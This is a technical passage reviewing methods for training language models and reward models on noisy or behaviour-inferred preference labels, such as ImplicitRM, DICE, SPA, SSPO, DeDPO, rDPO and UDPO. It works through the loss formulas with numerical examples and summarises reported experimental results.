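Suppose a developer treats the copied response as chosen and an uncopied response to the same prompt as rejected. If p = 0.7 and a = 0.2 for the uncopied response, there is a 65% chance that it is also satisfactory. Most such pairs are therefore ties on a scale that only separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory responses.

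ImplicitRM uses w to split each uncopied response between the two possible labels:

loss for an uncopied response = −w × log p − (1 − w) × log(1 − p)

A copied response has the ordinary loss, −log p. A second estimator learns a in the same way from the groups in which users are inclined to act. At each step, the method calculates p and a, derives the group weights from them, and updates both estimators with the weights held fixed.

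If the probability p that a response is good is 0.7, and users copy 20% of good responses and no bad ones, they copy 14% of all responses. Each copied response pushes the estimate of p up by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, measured on the score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. An uncopied response still has a probability of about 0.65 of being good, so it pushes the estimate down by only 0.7 − 0.65, or about 0.05. Averaged over all responses, the upward and downward pushes are both 0.042, so they cancel and the estimate stays at 0.7. If every uncopied response counted as bad, the downward push would be 0.7 instead of 0.05, and the estimate would fall to the copy rate of 0.14.

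Wang and colleagues prove that this balance holds in general. If the group weights equal the true probabilities, the loss is unbiased in the sense that its expected value is the same as it would be if the developer knew whether every user was satisfied. Their proof also assumes that, for a given response, whether a user is satisfied is independent of whether they are inclined to act.

The condition on the weights is hard to meet because the weights come from the estimates that the method is trying to learn. Copy counts determine only the product of p and a. If p were 0.2 and a were 0.7, users would also copy 14% of responses and the pushes would balance at those values too, but w would be 0.07 instead of 0.65. The losses for the two estimators are symmetric, so they don't determine which estimator should represent satisfaction and which the inclination to act. Separating the two requires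 other information or restrictions on what each estimator can learn.

The experiments can't fully show whether ImplicitRM does this for real users, because Wang and colleagues simulated the copying. They took three datasets with explicit scores (HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF), split the responses at the median score into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and generated copies at random with a probability that depended only on whether the response was satisfactory. All satisfactory responses were therefore equally likely to be copied, which leaves out the difference between definitions and small talk that motivated the method.

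The researchers compared predictions with the true labels using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average label. Treating uncopied responses as bad gave 0.12 on HelpSteer, 0.15 on UltraFeedback and 0.55 on PKU-SafeRLHF. ImplicitRM reached 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. The best rival method reached 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75, so most of the improvement comes from no longer treating uncopied responses as bad. ImplicitRM's advantage over doing so was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of satisfactory responses and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

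The reward model also helped in later training, which used reinforcement learning rather than DPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave safe answers to 93% of the harmful requests in HarmBench after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% for the simple rule and 91% for the best competing method.

ImplicitRM treats every instance of a user copying a response as proof that the user was satisfied with it. Wang and colleagues leave accidental actions to later work. Users may also deliberately copy a bad answer to correct it or to show a colleague what went wrong.

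### Correcting the loss and weighting the pairs

Recommender systems have a similar problem. They learn from purchases, clicks and likes, but people never saw most of the products they haven't bought. Training usually pairs an item the user chose with a random item they didn't choose, and some of these random items are false negatives, meaning the user would have liked them.

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct and Weight*, combine two remedies. The first corrects the average penalty from the random items. If a share q of them are false negatives, the average over all random items is a mixture of liked and disliked ones. Rearranging the mixture gives the average over the disliked items alone:

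corrected average = (average over random items − q × average over liked items) / (1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.1 and the penalty averages 1.2 over random items and 3.0 over items the user is known to like. The corrected average is (1.2 − 0.1 × 3.0)/0.9 = 1.0. The correction removes the estimated contribution of the false negatives without identifying any of them.

The second remedy is a weight for each pair:

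weight = exp(β × (score of the chosen item − score of the random item))

Here β only controls how sharply the weight changes, and is unrelated to the β in DPO. A pair gets more weight when the model already ranks the chosen item higher, and less when the random item scores higher and may be a false negative. Plain DPO tends to do the opposite. The weighting is fairly mild. The best results came at a β of about 0.8, and scores can differ by at most 1, so weights range from 0.45 to 2.23 before the loss rescales them.

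The experiments measured NDCG@20, which is higher when items the user liked appear near the top of a list of 20 recommendations. On a dataset of health products, the standard loss scored 0.1235, the correction alone 0.1243, the weight alone 0.1279, and the two together 0.1454. On all four datasets, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

One possible reason is that the remedies complement each other. The correction adjusts the total penalty without identifying which items are false negatives. The weight identifies likely false negatives, but it relies on the model's own scores, which can be biased, for example towards products that a shop shows to everyone.

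### Why more data doesn't remove these errors

More data helps a model learn the correct preferences when labels are flipped at random at a rate below one half. It helps less with errors in labels inferred from behaviour, because these errors follow the same pattern across many users.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about household budgets with a spreadsheet formula for some users and general advice for others. Each answer satisfies 70% of the users who see it. Satisfied users copy the formula 90% of the time and the advice 20% of the time, and dissatisfied users never copy, so the overall copy rates are 63% and 14%. The developer pairs users who saw different answers and creates a label whenever exactly one user in the pair copied.

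These labels favour the formula 91% of the time, even though the answers are equally good. DPO's ideal margin would therefore be about 2.3 in favour of the formula. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make that estimate more precise.

If the formula satisfies 60% of users and the advice satisfies 80%, 86% of the labels still favour the formula, even though it is the worse response. A noise-robust loss that assumes a flip rate below one half would therefore train the model to prefer the formula. Giving more weight to pairs whose labels the model agrees with would strengthen the error once the model had learned to favour formulas. Good results on randomly flipped labels are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle labels inferred from behaviour. To find out that the advice is better, the developer would need evidence other than copy counts, such as explicit ratings from some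 of the users who copied nothing.

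## Labels inferred from a model's own scores

A model trained with DPO can label new pairs without users or raters, because its implicit reward can score any response. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this in DICE, a training method they describe in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. The model generates 16 responses to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the chosen and rejected responses. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the current model as the reference model, and the cycle repeats.

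Suppose β is 0.1 and two responses have log-ratios of +2 and −1. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the model gives its own label a probability of σ(0.3), or 0.57. If that probability is accurate, about 43 in 100 such labels are wrong. A pair with a margin of 3 has a probability of 0.95, but both labels record only the winner, not the model's confidence. The next round of DPO doesn't recover this information, because every margin starts at zero under the new reference model.

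Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses makes narrow margins rarer. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between these two is on average about three times the gap between two random ones. But an extreme score is also more likely to contain a large error.

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues compared 500 of them with GPT-4o's judgements. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. The comparison probably favours the implicit reward, because the pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built by looking for large differences in that reward.

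Two rounds of DICE raised the length-controlled win rate of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 12.7% to 20.7%. The win rate of a model based on Llama 3 rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. With more DPO on the original pairs instead, Zephyr's win rate was 13.4% after one round and 5.0% after two. Chen and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from training on responses the current model writes, which would help whichever reasonable labeller was used. They saw no further improvement after three rounds.

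### Starting from a few thousand labels

DICE starts from a model already trained on a full preference dataset. *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses far fewer labels. It first applies DPO to about 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback. In each of three rounds, the model then generates two responses to each new prompt, labels them by implicit reward and trains on the labelled pairs.

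SPA also tries to limit the damage from wrong labels. In each round, it finds the 10% of pairs whose labels have the lowest probability under the model in training, and softens their loss:

loss = −0.9 × log σ(m) − 0.1 × log σ(−m)

Treating a doubtful label as 90% reliable reduces its weight in the gradient at a margin of zero from 0.5 to 0.4. This is a mild correction for a label that may be only 57% likely to be correct.

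Kim and colleagues use versions of the same model both to produce the labels and to look for errors in them, so they add a second step. They imitate a more strongly trained model by exaggerating the difference between the current model's score for each token and the reference model's. Apart from a normalising term, this multiplies every margin by the same factor and leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. Any new evidence about which labels are doubtful must therefore come from the normalising term.

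About nine-tenths of SPA's improvement came from the extra labels rather than from correcting them. The raw win rate against GPT-4 was 7.7% after DPO on the 2,000 pairs, and three rounds of self-labelling with no noise correction raised it to 19.9%. Softening the labels left it at 19.9%, and adding the exaggerated scores raised it to 21.1%.

The starting labels still mattered. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a version of Mistral 7B.

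| Share of UltraFeedback labels used | DPO on those labels | After two rounds of SPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1.7% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 3.3% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 18.5% |

Self-labelling added 2.5 points with the smallest set and about 7 points with each of the two largest. A better first model gives better labels, so the method builds on good starting labels more than it replaces them.

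### Length bias

The implicit reward has a strong taste for long responses. In the first round of DICE, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, whereas the labelled pairs in UltraFeedback had almost no gap. Each round of training on such labels makes the next set of responses longer. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty before they rank the responses:

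adjusted reward = implicit reward − α × length in characters

They search for the α that brings the average length gap closest to zero. A value of 0.023 reduced the gap from 1,031 characters to −21. The next table shows how this affected Zephyr after one round of training on self-labelled pairs alone. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate was 12.7% before that round.

| Penalty α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
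|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Almost all of the length-controlled gain disappears without the penalty. The unadjusted labels did worse than labels the same base model produced by following written instructions for judging responses, and those labels brought Zephyr to 15.4%.

The penalty relies on better responses being no longer than worse ones on average, which is roughly true of UltraFeedback but may be false for prompts that need detailed answers. DICE also mixes old labelled pairs into each round to stop the model from drifting towards its own errors. A half-and-half mixture gave 19.0% after one round, hardly different from 18.9%.

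SPA has no length penalty, and its results show signs of the same bias. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its raw win rate was 34.8%, compared with 25.4% for DPO on the starting labels, but its length-controlled win rate was only 25.0%, compared with 24.2% for DPO.

### A strong model against a weak one

An implicit reward compares two models, and the choice of the second one affects the labels. After one round of SPA, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 10.6%, and Kim and colleagues tried several ways of labelling the next round. Comparing the current model with the original starting model raised the win rate to 15.1%. Comparing it with the model from the previous round raised it to 13.7%, and using the current model's probabilities alone raised it to 12.8%.

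The comparison model helps by removing much of the effect that factors unrelated to quality have on a response's probability. Suppose response A has a log-probability of −200 under a strong model and −230 under a weak one, while response B has −150 and −160. The strong model assigns B the higher probability, perhaps only because B is shorter. But A's log-probability is 30 higher under the strong model than under the weak one, while B's is only 10 higher, so comparing the two models labels A as better.

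Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, apply this to any two models from the same family, whether or not one came from the other through DPO:

reward = log(probability under the strong model / probability under the weak model)

Across 221 pairs of models tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs whose better response people have verified, labels were generally more accurate when the two models differed more in overall quality. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance, when the models were equally good. Other differences between the models evidently matter too, because a Mistral model trained with DPO scored 77.2% when compared with the version from before that training, but only 71.9% when compared with the weaker base model.

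Xu and colleagues then add instructions to the prompt before computing the ratio, with different instructions for safety, for code and mathematics, and for chat. This raised the average RewardBench score from 77.2% to 82.6%. The same strong model scored 50.0% when prompted to choose the better response directly, so the ratio captures information that is missing from the model's direct judgments.

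The labels were also useful for training. They raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.9% with the plain ratio and 40.7% with the tailored instructions. Labels from ArmoRM, a leading reward model at the time, raised it to 55.2%, but the ratio's labels did better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions.

Dr. SoW needs no new human labels, but its strong model had already been trained on preference data. When neither model had preference training, the win rate with the plain ratio reached only 23.3%. The ratio also rewards any trait that distinguishes the strong model from the weak one. When Xu and colleagues applied the safety instructions to every prompt, the average response length on AlpacaEval grew from 1,899 to 2,850 characters, and the length-controlled win rate was 30.0%, about 10 points lower than with the plain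 ratio.

### Labelling responses that have no partner

Developers often have large collections of single responses, such as the example answers used in earlier training. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, a method that labels these responses using a reward threshold, δ. The reward is the response's average log-probability per word fragment, multiplied by β, and requires no reference model. Responses with a reward above δ get the pseudo-label "winning", and those below it get "losing". The loss then treats each response as if it had been compared with another whose reward is exactly δ.

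The small labelled set determines the threshold. SSPO estimates how rewards are distributed among the chosen and the rejected responses, then picks the δ with the lowest expected error:

error(δ) = P(winning) × P(reward < δ, given winning) + P(losing) × P(reward > δ, given losing)

Even the best threshold can mislabel many responses. If the two groups are the same size and their rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart, the best threshold is midway between the means and mislabels 31% of responses.

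Lee and colleagues prove that if the mean scores of winning and losing responses are far enough apart, there is a threshold that, with high probability, separates every winning response in the labelled set from every losing one. With 611 labelled pairs, a standard deviation of 1 and a required probability of 95%, the means must be about 9 apart, and a larger labelled set needs an even wider gap. Almost any rule could separate groups that distinct. The theorem also covers only the labelled responses, so it gives no error rate for the unlabelled ones. The researchers fairly describe it as a conceptual foundation.

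Using a single threshold δ for all prompts is also a problem because differences between prompts no longer cancel as they do in DPO. A routine answer to a question with a predictable form can score above δ, while an excellent answer in unusual language can score below it.

Because early pseudo-labels are the least reliable, SSPO changes the balance between the two kinds of data during training:

total loss = γ × labelled loss + (1 − γ) × pseudo-labelled loss

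The weight γ starts at 1 and decays exponentially until it reaches the labelled share of the data. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single responses, that share is about 3%.

The experiments used 611 preference pairs (1% of UltraFeedback) or 6,113 pairs (10%). The single responses came from UltraChat, a collection of example conversations. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

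| Method | Mistral 7B, 1% | Mistral 7B, 10% | Llama 3 8B, 1% | Llama 3 8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

SSPO's lead is large on Mistral, while on Llama 3 with 1% of the labels another self-training method reached 14.9%. SPA gains only one or two points over DPO here, much less than in its developers' main tests, which began with a weaker model. The schedule made a small difference, since Mistral still reached 26.0% and 29.3% with γ fixed at 0.5.

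It is less clear whether accurate pseudo-labels explain SSPO's lead. In one example, the trained model explains how to sew on a button in numbered steps, much like a well-organised UltraChat answer to a similar question. Training could produce this style by raising the probability of good example answers, even if the threshold sorted them badly. The starting models had already trained on UltraChat, which makes simple imitation less likely, but the comparison includes no model trained further on the same answers without pseudo-labels.

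A smaller test raises the same doubt. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to prefer the shortest of ten random words to the longest. They swapped half of the labels, so the labels carried no information about which word was shorter. SSPO nevertheless reached 75.7% accuracy with 10 labelled pairs, and fell to 56.3% with 100. The first figure can't be due to information in the labels, so it must come from chance or from something else in the data or the model.

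### Keeping the labels that several models support

*Learning from Noisy Preferences* describes Semi-DPO, a method for image generators. It first trains the generator only on the 21% of pairs where all five reward models agree with the human label. The trained generator then relabels the other pairs, and training continues on both groups.

Relabelling works differently for image generators that start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. The margin between two images can be computed at each step, and its sign gives the pseudo-label while its size gives the confidence. Semi-DPO accepts a pseudo-label only if its confidence is above a threshold, which varies by step because predictions are more accurate at some steps than at others. The same pair can have a usable label at one step and none at another.

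The generator's score on ImageReward, a reward model for images, rose from 0.569 after training on the clean pairs to 0.798 after one round of relabelling and 0.816 after two. This measure is partly circular, since ImageReward was also one of the models used to pick the clean pairs. But scores from MPS, a reward model not used to pick them, followed the same pattern, rising from 13.04 to 13.50 and then 13.51.

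Results were mixed on benchmarks that test whether an image matches its prompt. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* reports that its method scored 47.3 overall on GenEval with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 43.0 for ordinary DPO. With the larger SDXL, its method scored 58.4 and ordinary DPO 58.0. On T2I-CompBench++, ordinary DPO did better with SDXL in four of seven categories, including colour and texture.

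A confidence threshold works well only if the confidence estimates are accurate. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains reward models for individual users, therefore calibrates the scores so that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. It fits the calibration separately for each user, using only labelled comparisons. Each round then starts with a newly initialised reward model, so errors from earlier rounds can carry over only through the pseudo-labels.

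These methods need different starting materials and pass on different errors.

| Method | What it needs | Treatment of doubtful labels | Errors it can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | A model already trained with DPO, plus some of its labelled pairs | Trains on the best and worst of 16 responses | Length bias, unless a penalty removes it |
| SPA | About 2,000 labelled pairs | Softens the least confident 10% | Mistakes learned from the first labels, and length bias |
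| Dr. SoW | Two related models of unequal quality | Adds instructions suited to the prompt | Any habit that sets the strong model apart |
| SSPO | A few hundred labelled pairs and many single responses | Gives pseudo-labels little weight early on | A preference for predictable text |
| Semi-DPO | Many human-labelled pairs and five reward models | Leaves them out until confidence rises | Biases that the reward models share |

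### Correcting a biased labeller

High confidence is no protection against a consistent bias. If a labeller always favours illustrations over photographs, it can be confident and wrong on the same kind of pair every time. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use a small set of human labels to estimate and remove such errors. Their method, DeDPO, combines pseudo-labelling with a form of reweighting:

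loss = average loss with the labeller's labels, over all pairs + average of (loss with the human label − loss with the labeller's label), over the human-labelled pairs

The second part measures how much the labeller's mistakes change the loss on the human-labelled pairs, and corrects the total loss by that amount. Like the correction for unseen products in recommender systems, it adjusts an average without identifying which of the other labels are wrong. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample and the labeller is independent of them, the expected loss is the same as if humans had labelled every pair.

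For individual pairs, this amounts to changing the target. In ordinary DPO, the target is a probability of 1 that the chosen response is better. DeDPO keeps that target when the labeller and the human agree, but raises it above 1 when they disagree. In the experiments, half of each training batch had human labels, which makes the raised target 2. The pull towards the human label is then 2 − σ(m). At a margin of zero this is 1.5, three times as strong as in ordinary DPO, and it never falls below 1, however well the model learns the pair.

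Pham and colleagues had human labels for 1,250 pairs of images and labelled 3,750 more with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles text and images. Its labels matched human labels about 83% of the time. The scores below come from PickScore, a reward model for images.

| Labels used in training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
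| The same labels, with DeDPO's correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding the model's labels without correction made little difference, but with the correction both generators performed as well as when trained on four times as many human labels. The researchers had also used PickScore to select the training pairs, but the advantage over uncorrected labels remained when they repeated the test on randomly chosen pairs. On a dataset where Qwen agreed with people 93% of the time, there was less bias to remove, and the PickScore gain over uncorrected labels shrank to 0.02 or 0.03.

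Human judges saw a smaller difference than the table suggests. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model's images to the uncorrected model's 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. They preferred the model with 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time overall, a lead that is barely statistically significant.

An unbiased loss can still be noisy, so useless labels are better left out even with the correction. When Pham and colleagues flipped half of the added labels at random, DeDPO scored 21.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, above the 21.56 from uncorrected training but below the 21.76 from the human labels alone.

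DeDPO helped least when the generator labelled the pairs itself, raising the score from 21.79 to 21.84. A model trained on the human-labelled pairs tends to reproduce their labels, so its measured error on those pairs is close to zero even if its labels for other pairs are wrong. DeDPO's correction therefore works best with a labeller that was not trained on the human labels, which rules out the self-labelling that lets DICE and SPA do without a separate labeller.

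## What a weight does to the loss, and corrections that use one flip rate

DeDPO needs some human labels to measure how often the labeller is wrong. A developer without human labels may still have a rough idea of the flip rate, and several corrections use only that number. Working out how weights affect the margin a model should learn helps explain what these corrections do.

### How weights move the best margin

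Suppose that many people label the same pair of responses, A and B. Let q be the share of labels that favour A, and let u be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The margin m is then u for a label that favours A and −u for a label that favours B, so the average DPO loss is

average loss = −q × log σ(u) − (1 − q) × log σ(−u)

The slope of this loss is σ(u) − q. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(u) equals q, which gives

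best u = log(q / (1 − q))

Now give every label for A the weight w_A and every label for B the weight w_B. The slope is zero when q × w_A × (1 − σ(u)) equals (1 − q) × w_B × σ(u). Since σ(u)/(1 − σ(u)) is e^u, Qu and colleagues obtain

best u = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(w_A / w_B)

The two weights affect a pair's best margin only through their ratio. If a weight doesn't depend on which response is labelled as preferred, the ratio is 1 and the best margin doesn't change. For example, halving the weight of all pairs with long responses doesn't change the best margin of any of them. It does make the model fit the other pairs more closely, because all pairs share the model's parameters and training stops after a limited number of steps. But a weight of this kind can't undo the effect of flips on a pair's own best margin.

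Suppose 90 out of 100 people prefer A in a given pair, and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. On average, the labels come out as follows:

| | Label favours A | Label favours B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people who prefer A | 72 | 18 |
| 10 people who prefer B | 2 | 8 |
| All labels | 74 | 26 |

Flips lower the best margin from log(90/10), or 2.20, to log(74/26), or 1.05. The difference of 1.15 is the logarithm of 3.16, so restoring the original margin requires giving a label for A 3.16 times the weight of a label for B.

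This number also follows from the table. Of the 74 labels for A, 72 match what the person wanted, but only 8 of the 26 labels for B do. If each label's weight is the probability that it is unflipped, the weights are 72/74 and 8/26, and their ratio is 3.16. The 74 labels then count as 72 and the 26 as 8, which restores the split of 90 to 10.

Unfortunately, the right ratio depends on how strong the true preference is, even when the flip rate is the same for every pair.

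| True share preferring A | Share of labels for A after 20% flips | Best margin without flips | Best margin with flips | Weight ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.18 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 25.7 |

A developer who knew the first column would not need the labels. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the ideal weights in practice, and they use the formula as a guide to the form that learned weights should take.

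Equal random flips at a rate below one half shrink the lead of the preferred response but never reverse it. If p is the true share and η is the flip rate, then

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2η) × (p − 1/2)

In the example, a lead of 80 points shrinks to 48. The strength of the preference needs correcting, and a smaller lead is also harder to detect with a limited number of labels. Unequal flip rates are more harmful because they can make the labels favour the wrong response even when both rates are below one half. If 60% of people prefer A, and labels flip 30% of the time for those who prefer A but 10% of the time for the others, only 46% of labels favour A.

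### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell proposed the simplest correction, conservative DPO (cDPO), in 2023. It trains the model mostly on the label as given and partly on the opposite label:

cDPO loss = −(1 − η) × log σ(m) − η × log σ(−m)

SPA uses this formula, with η set to 0.1, for the pairs to which it assigns the lowest confidence. cDPO applies it to every pair, with η set to the developer's estimate of the flip rate.

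In the example, cDPO moves the best margin further from its true value. It gives 20% of each label's influence to the other response, so the effective share for A is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or 0.644, and the best margin falls from 1.05 to 0.59. The labels already contained the flips, and smoothing applies them a second time. Plain DPO would have the same best margin if 32% of labels were flipped.

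cDPO addresses a different problem. When a pair has a single label, plain DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that cDPO's gradient coefficient is DPO's minus η. With η at 0.2, the coefficient is zero at a margin of 1.39, and above that the gradient reduces the margin. This limits how firmly a model can memorise any label, including a wrong one. It does little about a flipped pair that the model has not memorised. At a margin of −3, the coefficient only falls from 0.953 under DPO to 0.753 under cDPO.

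### Subtracting the opposite label

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the opposite label where cDPO adds it. Their method is robust DPO (rDPO):

rDPO loss = [−(1 − η) × log σ(m) + η × log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2η)

When η is 0.2, the given label has weight 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 and the opposite label has weight −0.2/0.6 ≈ −0.33. In the example, the effective share for A is 1.33 × 0.74 − 0.33 × 0.26 = 0.90, so the best margin is again 2.20.

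The same two weights work for every pair, however strong the preference is. To see why, suppose a person prefers A. Let L_A be the ordinary DPO loss when the label is for A, and L_B the loss when the label is for B.

| What happens | Probability | rDPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| The label is correct | 0.8 | 1.33 × L_A − 0.33 × L_B |
| The label is flipped | 0.2 | 1.33 × L_B − 0.33 × L_A |
| Average | | L_A |

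The terms in L_B cancel, leaving the loss that the correct label would have produced. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove this for any flip rate below one half. They also point out that the argument doesn't depend on DPO's loss, so the same subtraction can correct other losses for preference pairs, as well as the training of a separate reward model. In their test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO matched the average reward from training on clean labels, while cDPO did slightly worse than plain DPO.

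With the negative weight, the rDPO loss is right on average, but its value for a single pair can be far from the true loss. At a flip rate of 20% and a margin of 3 in favour of the better response, the true loss is 0.05, while the rDPO loss is −0.95 if the label is correct and 4.05 if it is flipped. The standard deviation of the rDPO loss is 2.0 in this case, and rises to 7.3 at a flip rate of 40%. Training therefore takes more data to average out the errors. For a simplified class of models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive a guarantee that requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

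A second problem is that the loss has no lower limit. The gradient coefficient of rDPO is DPO's plus η/(1 − 2η), so with η at 0.2 it never falls below 0.33. Even after a model has memorised a label, right or wrong, each further unit of margin lowers the loss by about 0.33. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues accept that rDPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and rely on correct labels to outnumber the flipped ones.

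Finally, the developer has to know the flip rate. The theory takes it as given, but in practice Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's library for training language models, lists both cDPO and rDPO as options, each with one assumed flip rate between 0 and 0.5. The next table shows how the assumed rate affects the example, in which the true rate is 20% and the correct margin is 2.20.

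| Assumed flip rate | Best margin with cDPO | Best margin with rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 0.39 | none |

Overestimating the flip rate makes the best margin too small in cDPO and too large in rDPO. An overestimate of five points raises rDPO's best margin from 2.20 to 3.89, which corresponds to 98% of people preferring A. At an assumed rate of 26%, flips would account for every label in favour of B, and no finite margin is best at that rate or above.

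### Using the exact probability of a label

There is a third way to use the same assumption. If the model believes that a person prefers the chosen response with probability σ(m), and labels flip at rate η, then the label will appear with probability

P(label) = (1 − η) × σ(m) + η × σ(−m)

Training can simply make the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss that amounts to this. They call it unbiased direct preference optimisation (UDPO):

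UDPO loss = −log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], where a = η / (1 − η)

This loss is the negative logarithm of P(label) plus a constant. A matching loss, URM, trains a separate reward model. Luo and colleagues explain that the older cDPO loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, because it averages two logarithms where the exact loss takes the logarithm of an average. The rDPO loss, also an older correction, is an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels.

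In the example, the predicted share of labels for A is 0.8 × σ(u) + 0.2 × σ(−u). This matches the observed 74% when σ(u) is 0.90, so the best margin is 2.20, as with rDPO. The two methods have the same best margin at every assumed flip rate in the table above. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the UDPO loss in 2024 and rejected it as biased. The disagreement is partly about what "biased" means. The average UDPO loss differs from the average loss on clean labels, which is the bias they object to, but it is lowest at the correct margin.

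In practice, the methods differ in how strongly they push the model toward a pair's label during training. The figures below assume a flip rate of 20%. Negative values push the model away from the label.

| Loss | Pull at m = −3 | Pull at m = 0 | Pull at m = 1.39 | Pull at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.047 |
| cDPO | 0.753 | 0.300 | 0 | −0.153 |
| rDPO | 1.286 | 0.833 | 0.533 | 0.381 |
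| UDPO | 0.119 | 0.300 | 0.141 | 0.035 |

With η at 0.2, a flipped pair at −3 produces a gradient 3.4 times as large as that of a correctly labelled pair at +3 under both rDPO and UDPO, compared with twenty times under plain DPO. The ratio can never exceed 4, which is 0.8/0.2. Flipped pairs are a quarter as common as correct ones here, so their total gradient never exceeds that of the correct pairs as long as all margins are the same size. rDPO achieves this by increasing the gradient from every pair, while UDPO shrinks the gradient towards zero at both extremes. The UDPO loss is also bounded, and no single label can add more than 1.39 to it.

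At a margin of −3, the model's own estimates imply a probability of only 0.17 that the label is unflipped. UDPO's small pull there equals the pull from training on the label with a weight of 0.17 and on its reversal with a weight of 0.83. So although the developer sets only one flip rate, the effective weights differ from pair to pair, and their accuracy depends on those estimates.

Wang and colleagues argue that setting the assumed flip rate too high does no harm, a property they call downward compatibility. Their proof makes the strong assumption that the true preference is certain, so that every unflipped label for a pair would favour the same response. The correct margin is then infinite, and any assumed rate at or above the true one produces it. But if 10% of people really prefer B, too high a rate exaggerates the preference for A. In the example, an assumed rate of 25% turns a 90% preference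 into one of 98%, and any rate from 26% up turns it into certainty. Overestimating the flip rate therefore preserves the order of the responses but not the strength of the preference. The same limitation applies to their extension to flip rates that vary between pairs, which sets the assumed rate at least as high as the highest of them.

Assuming a higher flip rate also slows training, because the largest possible pull falls from 0.33 at a rate of 20% to 0.10 at 40%. Wang and colleagues offer a version called α-UDPO, which multiplies the loss by a constant so that the largest pull is 1. In their tests, it was less sensitive to the choice of setting.

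The UDPO experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, trained on dialogues and summaries with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels flipped, on top of any noise already in the data. GPT-5 then compared their responses with those of the same model before preference training. Averaged over all conditions, UDPO's win rate was 85.9% on Llama and 79.4% on Qwen, compared with 71.4% and 65.9% for plain DPO. UDPO's advantage over Dr. DPO, the best earlier robust method, was only 0.6 points on Llama and 2.8 on Qwen. On Llama summaries with 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO had the higher win rate, 82.9% to 77.2%.

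Much of UDPO's gain over DPO doesn't depend on the added flips. On summaries, UDPO led DPO on Llama by 14 points with no added flips and by 21 points with 40% added flips. Wang and colleagues attribute the 14-point lead to noise in the original labels. They may be right, but a loss whose gradient vanishes on extreme pairs could also help for other reasons, such as keeping the model closer to its starting point.

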